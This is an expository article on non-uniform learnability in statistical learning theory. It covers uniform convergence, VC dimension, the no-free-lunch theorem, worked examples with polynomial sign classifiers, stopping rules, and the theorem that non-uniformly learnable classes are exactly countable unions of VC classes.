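# Non-uniform learnability: how many samples it takes to compete with the best hypothesis when uniform convergence fails

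## Empirical error, uniform convergence and VC dimension

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. Its central problem is how many examples a learner needs to predict new cases nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen set. The classical answer, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and by Leslie Valiant in 1984, is a single number of examples for the whole set. Such a number exists only for sets that are not too rich, and the classical theory identifies exactly which sets those are. Non-uniform learnability is a weaker guarantee for richer sets, in which the number of examples may depend on the rule the learner has to match.

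### True error and empirical error

In binary classification, a learner receives instances labeled 0 or 1 and must then label new ones. An instance might be an email, with label 1 for spam. A hypothesis is a function $h$ that assigns a label to every possible instance, and a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ is a set of hypotheses. An unknown probability distribution $D$ generates pairs $(x,y)$ of an instance and its label, and the learner's sample $S$ consists of $m$ independent draws from $D$. The label need not be a function of the instance, so two identical emails may have different labels.

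The true error $L_D(h)$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels a new example from $D$. The empirical error $L_S(h)$ is the fraction of the sample that $h$ mislabels. A learner can compute only the empirical error. For a single hypothesis, fixed before the data arrive, this is hardly a handicap, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large gap:

$$P\big(|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

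With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.05$ the right-hand side is $2e^{-5}$, about 1.3%.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a hypothesis picked after looking at the sample, and the empirical error of such a hypothesis can be far from its true error. Suppose that instances are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and that every label is 1. The hypothesis that outputs 1 on the $m$ sample points and 0 everywhere else has empirical error 0 but true error 1, since a new instance almost surely misses those points.

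Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the rule that returns a hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ with the lowest empirical error, breaking ties in any way. If $\mathcal H$ contains all such memorizing hypotheses, ERM may return one of them. So the merits of ERM depend on the class, and the theory needs a standard of success. The usual one, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), is PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". A class $\mathcal H$ is PAC learnable if there are a learner $A$ and a sample size $m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that, for every accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, every distribution $D$, every $h\in\mathcal H$ and every $m\ge m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta)$,

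$$L_D(A(S))\le L_D(h)+\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

The hypothesis $h$ on the right is the comparator, whose true error the learner must nearly match. The same sample size suffices for every comparator and every distribution, so the learner in effect competes with the best hypothesis in the class.

This is the agnostic setting, which makes no assumption about the labels. The learner is compared with the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$. If the best spam filter in $\mathcal H$ mislabels 30% of emails, a learner that mislabels 32% succeeds at $\varepsilon=0.02$. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ makes no errors, so the learner's true error must be at most $\varepsilon$.

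### Why uniform convergence is enough

ERM works whenever empirical errors are trustworthy across the whole class. A class has the uniform convergence property if there is a sample size $m^{\mathrm{UC}}_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that, for every distribution and every sample at least that large, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }h\in\mathcal H\text{ at once.}$$

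Uniform convergence requires the empirical error to be close to the true error for all hypotheses at once. Hoeffding's inequality makes bad samples rare for each hypothesis separately, but different hypotheses can have different bad samples, and together these may include every possible sample. In the memorizing example they do, because every sample is bad for the hypothesis built from it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, describes uniform convergence as a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee.

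Suppose now that a sample is good in this sense with $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Let $h_S$ be the output of ERM and $h$ any comparator in the class. Then

$$\begin{aligned}L_D(h_S)&\le L_S(h_S)+\varepsilon/2 &&\text{(uniform convergence)}\\&\le L_S(h)+\varepsilon/2 &&\text{(ERM picks the lowest empirical error)}\\&\le L_D(h)+\varepsilon &&\text{(uniform convergence).}\end{aligned}$$

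So ERM learns the class with $m^{\mathrm{UC}}_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon/2,\delta)$ examples.

Every finite class has the uniform convergence property. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the chance that some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most $2|\mathcal H|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. This is at most $\delta$ once $m\ge\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 738 examples for a single hypothesis, 2,120 for a thousand and 3,501 for a million. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, but the formula gives no finite bound for an infinite class.

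### Shattering and VC dimension

An infinite class can label a finite set of points in only finitely many ways. For example, there are infinitely many thresholds on the real line, where $h_a(x)=1$ if $x<a$ and 0 otherwise, but on ten distinct points they produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) defines the growth function of a class as the largest number of labellings the class produces on any $m$ points.

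A class shatters a set of $k$ points if it produces all $2^k$ possible labellings of them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size. One shattered set of $k$ points is enough to show that the VC dimension is at least $k$, but showing that it is below $k$ requires showing that the class shatters no set of $k$ points.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Intervals, which label the points inside them 1, have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) extended this result in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* to unions of at most $s$ intervals, which have VC dimension $2s$.

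The running example is the signs of polynomials on the real line. Let $\mathcal H_n$ be the class of hypotheses $h_p(x)=1$ if $p(x)\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n$. The VC dimension of $\mathcal H_n$ is $n+1$.

- *At least $n+1$.* Take any $n+1$ distinct points and any labelling of them. Some polynomial of degree at most $n$ passes through the value $1$ at each point with label 1 and $-1$ at each point with label 0. Its sign gives the labelling.
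- *At most $n+1$.* Take $n+2$ points in increasing order with alternating labels, and suppose that a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $n$ gives those labels. Add a constant to $p$ so small that its negative values at these points stay negative. Its other values there become strictly positive, so the new polynomial changes sign between each point and the next, $n+1$ times in all. It therefore has $n+1$ roots, more than its degree allows.

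The degree-2 polynomial $p(x)=(x-0.5)(x-1.5)$ fits the labels 1, 0, 1 at the points 0, 1 and 2, where it takes the values 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. Adding the point 3 with label 0 requires a third sign change, so the polynomial must have degree at least 3.

A polynomial of degree $n$ has $n+1$ coefficients, so it is tempting to read VC dimension as a count of parameters. The class of hypotheses that output the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ is the standard counterexample. It has the single parameter $\omega$ and infinite VC dimension. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives an explicit proof, with the points $x_i=2\pi\cdot10^{-i}$ and the labels $+1$ and $-1$. For any labelling of $x_1,\dots,x_k$, set

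$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}10^i\Big).$$

For three points with labels $-1,+1,-1$ this is $\omega=\frac12(1+10+1000)=505.5$. The angles $\omega x_i$ are then 50.55, 5.055 and 0.5055 full turns. A sine is positive when the fractional part of the turn is between zero and one half, and negative when it is between one half and one, so the signs are $-,+,-$. The same recipe works for any number of points. VC dimension measures the range of labellings that a class can produce, regardless of how few numbers are needed to specify one hypothesis.

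### The fundamental theorem

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class either, for every $m$, produces all $2^m$ labellings on some set of $m$ points, or has a growth function of at most $m^{d+1}+1$, where $d$ is its VC dimension. Polynomial growth is slow enough for uniform convergence.

Their argument replaces the unobservable true error with a second, imaginary sample of the same size $m$. If some hypothesis has a gap above $\varepsilon$ between its empirical and true errors, then with probability at least one half it also has a gap of at least $\varepsilon/2$ between its empirical errors on the two samples, provided $m\ge 2/\varepsilon^2$. On these $2m$ points together, the class has no more distinct behaviours than its growth function allows. For each behaviour, a random split of the $2m$ points into two halves produces a gap that large with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2m/8}$.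 With $\Gamma$ for the growth function, this yields

$$P\Big(\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 4\,\Gamma(2m)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2m/8}.$$

If $\Gamma$ is polynomial, the exponential factor shrinks faster than $\Gamma$ grows, so the bound goes to zero for every distribution. The constants are loose. For thresholds, where $\Gamma(2m)=2m+1$, the bound at $\varepsilon=0.05$ drops to 0.05 only after about 51,000 examples.

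The fundamental theorem of statistical learning adds the converse. For binary labels, these properties of a class are equivalent:

- it has finite VC dimension;
- it has the uniform convergence property;
- it is PAC learnable, in the realizable or the agnostic setting;
- ERM learns it.

Blumer and colleagues connected the VC dimension to Valiant's model of learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give the theorem in a quantitative form: in the agnostic setting, the number of examples that a class of VC dimension $d$ requires is, up to constant factors that are the same for all classes,

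$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For signs of polynomials of degree at most 9, $d=10$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the expression is about $13/0.01=1{,}300$. Raising the degree to 19 gives 2,300, while halving $\varepsilon$ at degree 9 gives 5,200. These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the requirement scales, not the actual sample size. The requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ because labels can be noisy, and it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$ from one with probability $\frac12-\varepsilon$. In the realizable setting, the requirement grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$.

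### No free lunch

The reason that infinite VC dimension rules out PAC learning is a no-free-lunch theorem, and its quantitative form will matter again. Suppose that $\mathcal H$ shatters a set $C$ of $2m$ points. Then for every learner $A$ that receives $m$ examples there are a distribution $D$ and a hypothesis $h\in\mathcal H$ with $L_D(h)=0$ such that

$$L_D(A(S))\ge\tfrac18\quad\text{with probability at least }\tfrac17.$$

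For the proof, let $D$ pick points uniformly from $C$, and choose the true labelling of $C$ uniformly at random from all $2^{2m}$ possibilities. Since $\mathcal H$ shatters $C$, some hypothesis in the class agrees with the chosen labelling. A sample of $m$ examples contains at most $m$ distinct points, so at least half of $C$ remains unseen. The sample gives no information about the labels of unseen points, so the learner is wrong on each with probability $\frac12$. Its expected error, averaged over the labellings, is therefore at least $\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac14$, and so it is at least $\frac14$ for some labelling. Fix that labelling, and let $q$ be the probability that the error is at least $\frac18$. The error is at most 1, so $\frac14\le q+(1-q)\frac18$, which gives $q\ge\frac17$.

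No learner, however much computation it uses, can guarantee low error from 100 examples for a class that shatters 200 points. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters some set of $2m$ points for every $m$, so no sample size is enough and the class is not PAC learnable.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, sharpened the argument for finite VC dimension by making most of the sample uninformative. They put probability $1-8\varepsilon$ on one point of a shattered set of $d$ points and spread the remaining $8\varepsilon$ evenly over the other $d-1$. Most draws then repeat the heavy point, and a learner needs at least $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples if $d\ge2$, $\varepsilon\le\frac18$ and $\delta\le\frac1{100}$. For $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this lower bound is 3 examples, while the explicit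 upper bound of Blumer and colleagues for the realizable setting is 5,618. Neither is a good estimate of the number of examples actually needed, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to optimize their constants. The results are useful because both bounds grow with $d/\varepsilon$.

### Polynomials of every degree

Let $\mathcal H$ be the union of all the classes $\mathcal H_n$, which consists of the signs of polynomials of any degree. It shatters every finite set of points, because a polynomial of high enough degree can take any prescribed values at those points. So its VC dimension is infinite, and uniform convergence fails.

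The failure is easy to exhibit, since the memorizing hypothesis from the beginning is itself the sign of a polynomial, as an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook asks the reader to show. With instances uniform between 0 and 1 and every label 1, take the sample points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and set

$$p(x)=-\prod_{i=1}^m(x-x_i)^2.$$

This polynomial is zero at the sample points and negative everywhere else, so the hypothesis outputs 1 at the sample points and 0 everywhere else. So for every sample size $m$, the class contains a hypothesis with empirical error 0 and true error 1. The constant polynomial $p(x)=1$ has empirical and true error 0. ERM can return either hypothesis, even though the first polynomial has degree $2m$ and the second has degree 0.

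Each polynomial nevertheless belongs to some $\mathcal H_n$ of VC dimension $n+1$, and a learner restricted to that class needs on the order of $(n+1+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples to compete with that polynomial. This number is finite for each polynomial but grows without bound as $n$ increases, so a guarantee may still be possible if its sample size can depend on the comparator.

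## What non-uniform learnability requires

The no-free-lunch argument works against every learner for polynomials because the sample size $m$ is fixed first, and a polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ is then chosen so that $m$ examples are too few. In non-uniform learnability, the comparator is fixed first, and the sample size may depend on it.

### The definition

A hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ is non-uniformly learnable if there are a learner $A$ and a sample size $m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ such that, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, every $h\in\mathcal H$, every $m\ge m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ and every distribution $D$,

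$$L_D(A(S))\le L_D(h)+\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

The inequality is the same as in PAC learnability. With $m_0$ for the required sample size, the two definitions differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{PAC:}\quad&\exists A\;\;\forall\varepsilon,\delta\;\;\exists m_0\;\;\forall h\;\;\forall D\\ \text{non-uniform:}\quad&\exists A\;\;\forall\varepsilon,\delta\;\;\forall h\;\;\exists m_0\;\;\forall D\end{aligned}$$

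The sample size has moved past the comparator. Any PAC learnable class is therefore also non-uniformly learnable, with a sample size that happens to be the same for every $h$. The sample size still comes before the distribution, so it cannot be tuned to easy data. (Moving it past $D$ as well gives a weaker notion, consistency.)

The definition requires a single learner $A$ that works for every comparator $h$, without being told which one matters. If $A$ could depend on $h$, every class would qualify, because the learner that ignores its data and always returns $h$ has true error exactly $L_D(h)$.

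The signs of polynomials show how this can work. Take the realizable setting, and let the learner return the sign of a polynomial of the lowest degree that fits the whole sample. Blumer and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that fits the sample and lies in a class of VC dimension $d$ has true error at most $\varepsilon$ once

$$m\ge\max\Big(\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta,\;\frac{8d}\varepsilon\log_2\frac{13}\varepsilon\Big).$$

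If the true labels come from a polynomial of degree $n$, the lowest-degree fit has degree at most $n$, so it lies in $\mathcal H_n$ and the bound applies with $d=n+1$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 562 examples for a constant, 2,248 for a cubic and 56,179 for degree 99. These sample sizes suffice for every distribution of instances. ERM has no such guarantee, since it may return the memorizing polynomial of degree $2m$.

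### Competing with every hypothesis at once

For a fixed sample size, the definition's guarantee against one comparator at a time is no weaker than a guarantee against the best hypothesis, by an elementary argument.

Fix $m$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and let $\mathcal H(m)$ be the set of hypotheses whose required sample size is at most $m$. For each $h$ in this set, the event $E_h$ that $L_D(A(S))\le L_D(h)+\varepsilon$ has probability at least $1-\delta$. Only the right side of the inequality depends on $h$, so if $h$ has lower true error than $g$, then $E_h$ is contained in $E_g$. If $\mathcal H(m)$ has a best member $h^*$, then $E_{h^*}$ is contained in all the other events, so the learner competes with every hypothesis in $\mathcal H(m)$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, without a union bound.

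There may be no best member. In that case, take hypotheses $h_1,h_2,\dots$ whose true errors decrease to the infimum, the greatest lower bound of the errors in $\mathcal H(m)$. The events $E_{h_1},E_{h_2},\dots$ shrink, and the probability of their intersection is the limit of their probabilities, which is still at least $1-\delta$. In both cases, then,

$$L_D(A(S))\le\inf_{h\in\mathcal H(m)}L_D(h)+\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

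As $m$ grows, $\mathcal H(m)$ expands and eventually takes in any given hypothesis.

$\mathcal H$ may have no best hypothesis to compete with. Suppose that the instances are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the true label is 1 up to $\frac12$, 0 from there to $\frac34$, 1 from there to $\frac78$, and so on, alternating infinitely often. A nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so no polynomial reproduces these labels. A polynomial of degree $n$ can match the first $n+1$ intervals, which leaves an error of $2^{-n}/3$. The infimum of the error over the class is therefore 0, but no hypothesis attains it, so "the best hypothesis" can only mean hypotheses with error arbitrarily close to 0. To have true error at most 0.1, it is enough to compete at $\varepsilon=0.05$ with a cubic that matches the first four intervals, whose error is $\frac1{24}\approx0.042$.

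That choice of comparator depended on the distribution. If the labelling stays the same but each of the first 100 intervals has probability 1%, every cubic has true error at least 48%, and a comparator with error 5% or less needs degree 89 or more. Although $m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ does not depend on $D$, the number of examples needed to come near the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ does, because $D$ determines which hypotheses are good. Much of the disagreement over whether the definition is useful comes from this difference.

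### From target complexity to comparators

The notion began in the realizable setting. Sterkenburg traces it to work by Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai that appeared in 1988, and in 1994 under the title *Nonuniform Learnability*. In their model, a target hypothesis in the class labels every instance. *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability* (Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen, 2025) restates the guarantee as one that may depend on the target but not on the distribution of instances. Their model is the definition above restricted to comparators with $L_D(h)=0$.

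Blumer and colleagues developed a similar idea that also accounts for computation. They assign each hypothesis a size, such as the number of intervals in a union of intervals. The learner must run in polynomial time and use a number of examples polynomial in the target's size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. For unions of intervals, their learner sorts the examples and puts one interval around each unbroken run of positive ones. This fits the data with as few intervals as possible, so it never uses more than the target has. Unions of at most $s$ intervals have VC dimension $2s$, and the bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ is 1,124 examples for one interval and 11,236 for ten. Convex polygons with at most $s$ edges have VC dimension $2s+1$, and the bound at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is 3,933 examples for triangles and 7,304 for hexagons. Both classes have infinite VC dimension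 when the size is unlimited.

The running-time requirement is a real restriction. For unions of axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, finding the smallest number of rectangles that fits the data is NP-hard, so always returning the simplest fit is computationally intractable, although the statistical argument still holds.

*Results on learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension* (Linial, Mansour and Rivest, 1991) uses the term dynamic sampling for learners that may examine more examples when the target is more complex. Its 1988 conference version introduced the term and used the method to show that various classes of infinite VC dimension are learnable. Linial and colleagues also studied "approximating from examples", where the target need not belong to the class. The agnostic definition in *Understanding Machine Learning* is more general still, because the labels need not follow any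 target, and the comparator takes the target's place.

### Stopping in the realizable setting

A learner that satisfies the definition receives $m$ examples and returns a hypothesis. The definition gives no way to check whether $m$ was large enough, because $m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ depends on an unknown $h$. Under dynamic sampling, the learner decides when to stop, so it needs a stopping rule that is reliable for every target.

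In the realizable setting such a rule exists. Let $\mathcal H$ be the union of classes $\mathcal H_0,\mathcal H_1,\dots$ with VC dimensions $d_0,d_1,\dots$, and split the failure probability among them by setting $\delta_n=\delta/2^{n+1}$. In round $n$ the learner extends its sample to

$$M_n=\max\Big(\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2{\delta_n},\;\frac{8d_n}\varepsilon\log_2\frac{13}\varepsilon\Big)$$

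examples (or keeps it, if it is already that large). If some hypothesis in $\mathcal H_n$ fits all of them, the learner returns it and stops. Otherwise it goes on to round $n+1$.

The learner can go wrong only by stopping at a hypothesis that fits the sample but has true error above $\varepsilon$. By the bound of Blumer and colleagues again, the chance that $\mathcal H_n$ contains such a hypothesis in round $n$ is at most $\delta_n$. This holds even if the target lies outside $\mathcal H_n$, because the bound concerns the sets of points where hypotheses disagree with the target, and comparing every hypothesis with one fixed target does not change which sets of points the class shatters. By the union bound, the chance of a bad stop in any round is at most $\sum_n\delta_n=\delta$. The union bound does not require the rounds to be independent, so the learner can reuse its old examples. The learner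 must stop by the first round whose class contains the target, because the target fits the sample.

For polynomials at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the VC-dimension term is always the larger one, so $M_n$ is 562, 1,124, 1,686, 2,248 and so on. A learner facing a cubic target therefore stops after at most 2,248 examples, the same number the bound gives when the degree is known in advance. It may stop earlier, for instance if two of the cubic's roots are so close together that no example falls between them and a straight line fits. The line's true error is then still at most $\varepsilon$, except in the cases that $\delta$ already covers.

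This rule relies on a list of classes with known VC dimensions. Benedek and Itai showed more generally that the obligation to commit to a hypothesis after finitely many examples does not change which classes are learnable in their model. One way to see why is to take any non-uniform learner $A$, whose sample sizes may be unknown, and test its output on fresh data. In round $k=1,2,\dots$:

1. Give $A$ a fresh sample of $2^k$ examples, which produces a candidate $g_k$.
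2. Test $g_k$ on $t_k=\lceil\frac{12}\varepsilon\ln\frac{2^{k+1}}\delta\rceil$ further examples.
3. Stop and return $g_k$ if it mislabels at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of them.

Let $h$ be the target and $k^*$ the first round $k$ with $2^{k}\ge m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon/4,\delta/4,h)$. Three things can go wrong, two of which involve a test. Chernoff's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that is sharper for small error rates, bounds the probabilities of those two.

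- A candidate with true error above $\varepsilon$ passes its test. In round $k$ this has probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon t_k/8}\le\delta/2^{k+1}$, which adds up to at most $\delta/2$ over all rounds.
- In round $k^*$, the learner $A$ produces a candidate with true error above $\varepsilon/4$. By the definition of non-uniform learnability, this has probability at most $\delta/4$.
- In round $k^*$, a candidate with true error at most $\varepsilon/4$ fails its test. This has probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon t_{k^*}/12}\le\delta/4$.

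So with probability at least $1-\delta$ the procedure stops by round $k^*$ and returns a hypothesis with true error at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $A$ needs 1,000 examples for this target at the stricter accuracy. Then $k^*=10$, and ten rounds use 2,046 examples for training and about 9,000 for testing. Most of the examples here go to testing, but each round's test needs only about 83 more than the one before.

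### Why an agnostic learner cannot stop

Both stopping rules compare a candidate with a known benchmark. In the realizable setting the best true error is 0, so for $\varepsilon=0.05$ a candidate with 3% error is good enough and one with 30% error is not. In the agnostic setting, 30% may be the lowest error that noisy labels allow, or a polynomial of degree 50 may have error 0. Testing the candidate on more data estimates its error more precisely but doesn't show whether such a polynomial exists.

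No rule avoids this for signs of polynomials. Suppose the instances are uniform between 0 and 1 and each label is a fair coin toss. Every hypothesis then has true error $\frac12$, and a learner that always stops eventually must stop here too. Suppose it stops within 1,000 examples with probability at least 0.9.

Now choose 50 million points at random from the same interval, give each a permanent label by a coin toss, and let $D$ draw instances uniformly from these points. Some polynomial produces exactly these labels, so the best true error in the class is 0. But the first 1,000 examples look exactly like the coin-toss data unless some point comes up twice, which has probability at most $1000^2/(2\cdot 50{,}000{,}000)=1\%$. So with probability at least 0.89, the learner stops within 1,000 examples as before. It has seen the labels of at most 1,000 of the 50 million points, and its output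 is wrong on about half of the rest. This is an average over the random points and labels, so at least one fixed choice of them is as bad. If the learner needs a million examples to stop on the coin tosses, the same construction works with more points.

The one safe case for stopping is a candidate whose true error is itself at most $\varepsilon$, since no hypothesis has error below 0.

None of this contradicts non-uniform learnability in the agnostic setting, which the class of all polynomial signs satisfies. The polynomial that fits 50 million random labels has a degree in the tens of millions, so its required sample size is also enormous. At 1,000 examples, the definition guarantees only that the learner competes with $\mathcal H(1000)$, not with that polynomial. The learner can return a hypothesis that meets the corresponding guarantee at every sample size, but it cannot certify that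 the rest of $\mathcal H$ contains nothing better.

### Is the definition useful?

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David themselves raise the main objection to non-uniform learnability, which is that it doesn't tell someone about to collect data how many examples they need to do as well as the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$. The number it gives depends on the best hypothesis, which is unknown. PAC learnability gives a number that doesn't depend on it, so they conclude that for this purpose "PAC learning is the only useful definition of learnability".

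The objection has limited force, because PAC learning doesn't give the number of examples needed to come close to the best possible predictor of any kind either. The PAC sample size is enough for the learner to be nearly as good as the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$, but that hypothesis may be poor. For polynomials, we can always restrict the class to degree 3 and get a definite number, but that number is useful only if cubics predict the data well.

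Sterkenburg's reply starts from a different use of the theory, which is to assess the hypothesis a learner outputs after training on $m$ examples. Structural risk minimization, the standard learner for non-uniformly learnable classes, has two bounds on the true error of its output. The first is the output's empirical error plus a term that depends on the class from which the learner selected it. That class is known after training, so anyone can compute the bound. The second is the true error of the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ plus a term that depends on the class containing that best hypothesis. That class is unknown, and Sterkenburg concedes that this makes the second bound less clearly interesting than its counterpart for ERM. Sterkenburg also cautions that both bounds describe the procedure before the sample arrives, so inferring one true error from one observed empirical error takes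 a further step of reasoning.

The computable bound only partly answers the objection, because a validation set is a simpler way to get one. As *Understanding Machine Learning* notes, a validation set gives an estimate of the true error for any learner, including one that satisfies no guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality applies to that estimate because the held-out examples played no part in the choice of hypothesis. Non-uniform learnability adds a statement about the hypotheses the learner did not return, which held-out data cannot supply. For each sample size, it identifies a set of comparators that the learner already matches under every distribution.

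That is most useful to someone whose data set is already fixed. In the realizable setting with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the learner that returns the lowest-degree fit is reliable for every target of degree up to 16 with 10,000 examples, and up to 177 with 100,000. Nobody has to choose the degree beforehand. Someone who can keep collecting data is in a similar position. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) regard this as the usual situation in practice and consider the worst-case PAC numbers too pessimistic for it. The objection still fully applies to someone who must decide in advance how much data to collect and has no idea how complex a hypothesis the problem will need.

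## Which hypothesis classes are non-uniformly learnable

Signs of polynomials have infinite VC dimension as a whole, but they split by degree into classes of VC dimension 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the learner that returns the lowest-degree fit relies on that split. Every non-uniformly learnable class splits in a similar way, and every class that splits like this is non-uniformly learnable. For binary labels, a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ is non-uniformly learnable if and only if it is a countable union of VC classes:

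$$\mathcal H=\bigcup_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathcal H_n,\qquad \mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal H_n)<\infty\ \text{ for every }n.$$

The VC dimensions may grow without limit as $n$ increases. Bousquet and colleagues credit the theorem to Benedek and Itai. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) proves a counterpart for learners that predict one example at a time, with classes of finite Littlestone dimension in place of VC classes.

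Only an infinite union of VC classes can fail to be a VC class. The growth function of a finite union is at most the sum of the growth functions of its parts. If each part is a VC class, this sum is bounded by a polynomial in $m$ and eventually falls below $2^m$, so the union is a VC class too. A finite union of PAC learnable classes is therefore PAC learnable, but a countable union may not be. A countable union of non-uniformly learnable classes is always non-uniformly learnable, because each of them is a countable union of PAC learnable classes, and so is their union.

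### Grouping hypotheses by required sample size

Suppose that a learner $A$ learns $\mathcal H$ non-uniformly, with sample size $m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$. The proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* fixes one accuracy and one failure probability and groups the hypotheses by the number of examples they require:

$$\mathcal H_n=\{h\in\mathcal H:\ m_{\mathcal H}(\tfrac18,\tfrac17,h)\le n\}.$$

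Every hypothesis has a finite required sample size, so the groups together make up $\mathcal H$. It remains to show that each group $\mathcal H_n$ is a VC class, and its VC dimension is at most $2n$.

To see this, suppose that $\mathcal H_n$ shatters a set $C$ of $k$ points, and let the instances under $D$ be uniformly distributed over $C$. After $n$ examples, at least $k-n$ of the points remain unseen. By the averaging argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem, with $k$ points instead of $2m$, the learner's expected error is therefore at least $\frac12(1-\frac nk)$ for at least one labelling of $C$.

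That labelling comes from some hypothesis in $\mathcal H_n$, whose true error is then 0. By the definition of the group, $n$ examples are enough for $A$ to compete with it. So the error of $A$ is at most $\frac18$, except with probability at most $\frac17$, and even then it is at most 1. Its expected error is at most $\frac67\cdot\frac18+\frac17=\frac14$. Hence

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac nk\Big)\le\tfrac14,\quad\text{which means}\quad k\le 2n.$$

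The textbook's proof of this step uses the fundamental theorem instead, and van Erven (2021), in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for "Understanding Machine Learning"*, points out two gaps in it. A PAC learner must succeed for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but the grouping provides a guarantee for only one pair. The textbook also intends a PAC learner to return a member of the class it learns, while $A$ may return a hypothesis outside $\mathcal H_n$. Van Erven repairs the proof by applying the no-free-lunch result directly, with smaller constants such as $\frac1{16}$ and $\frac1{14}$. The calculation above also applies that result directly, but it can keep the original constants because it counts the unseen points exactly. Both arguments allow the learner to return any hypothesis. Randomizing does not help the learner either, since the no-free-lunch theorem in Sutherland's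 *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (2025) also covers randomized learners.

The bound $2n$ limits the set of hypotheses that any learner can compete with using few examples. Polynomials of degree at most 2,000 have VC dimension 2,001, so they cannot all belong to $\mathcal H_{1000}$. For every learner, some polynomial of degree at most 2,000 therefore needs more than 1,000 examples at $\varepsilon=\frac18$ and $\delta=\frac17$. Which polynomials need more depends on the learner, which can favour some high-degree polynomials over some low-degree ones.

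The proof needs a guarantee only at a single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$, and only for distributions on which some hypothesis makes no errors. With $\varepsilon=\delta=\frac14$, the same calculation gives $k\le8n$. So a class is a countable union of VC classes if some learner achieves error at most 25% with probability at least 75% on noiseless data, even if the number of examples it needs depends on the target. By the other half of the theorem, some learner then achieves every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with arbitrary labels. Realizable and agnostic non-uniform learnability are therefore equivalent, as are realizable and agnostic PAC learnability.

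### Splitting the failure probability

For the converse, suppose that $\mathcal H$ is a union of VC classes $\mathcal H_1,\mathcal H_2,\dots$. Each class has the uniform convergence property, so at each sample size we can bound the gap between empirical and true error for the whole class, with a failure probability we choose. As in the stopping rule for the realizable setting, we allow $\mathcal H_n$ a failure probability of $\delta/2^n$. By the union bound, the gap bounds then hold in all the classes at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

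The gap bound is wider for later classes, but the increase is modest because the required sample size depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm. At any fixed sample size, the bounds for very late classes exceed 1 and are uninformative, but the bound for any one class shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

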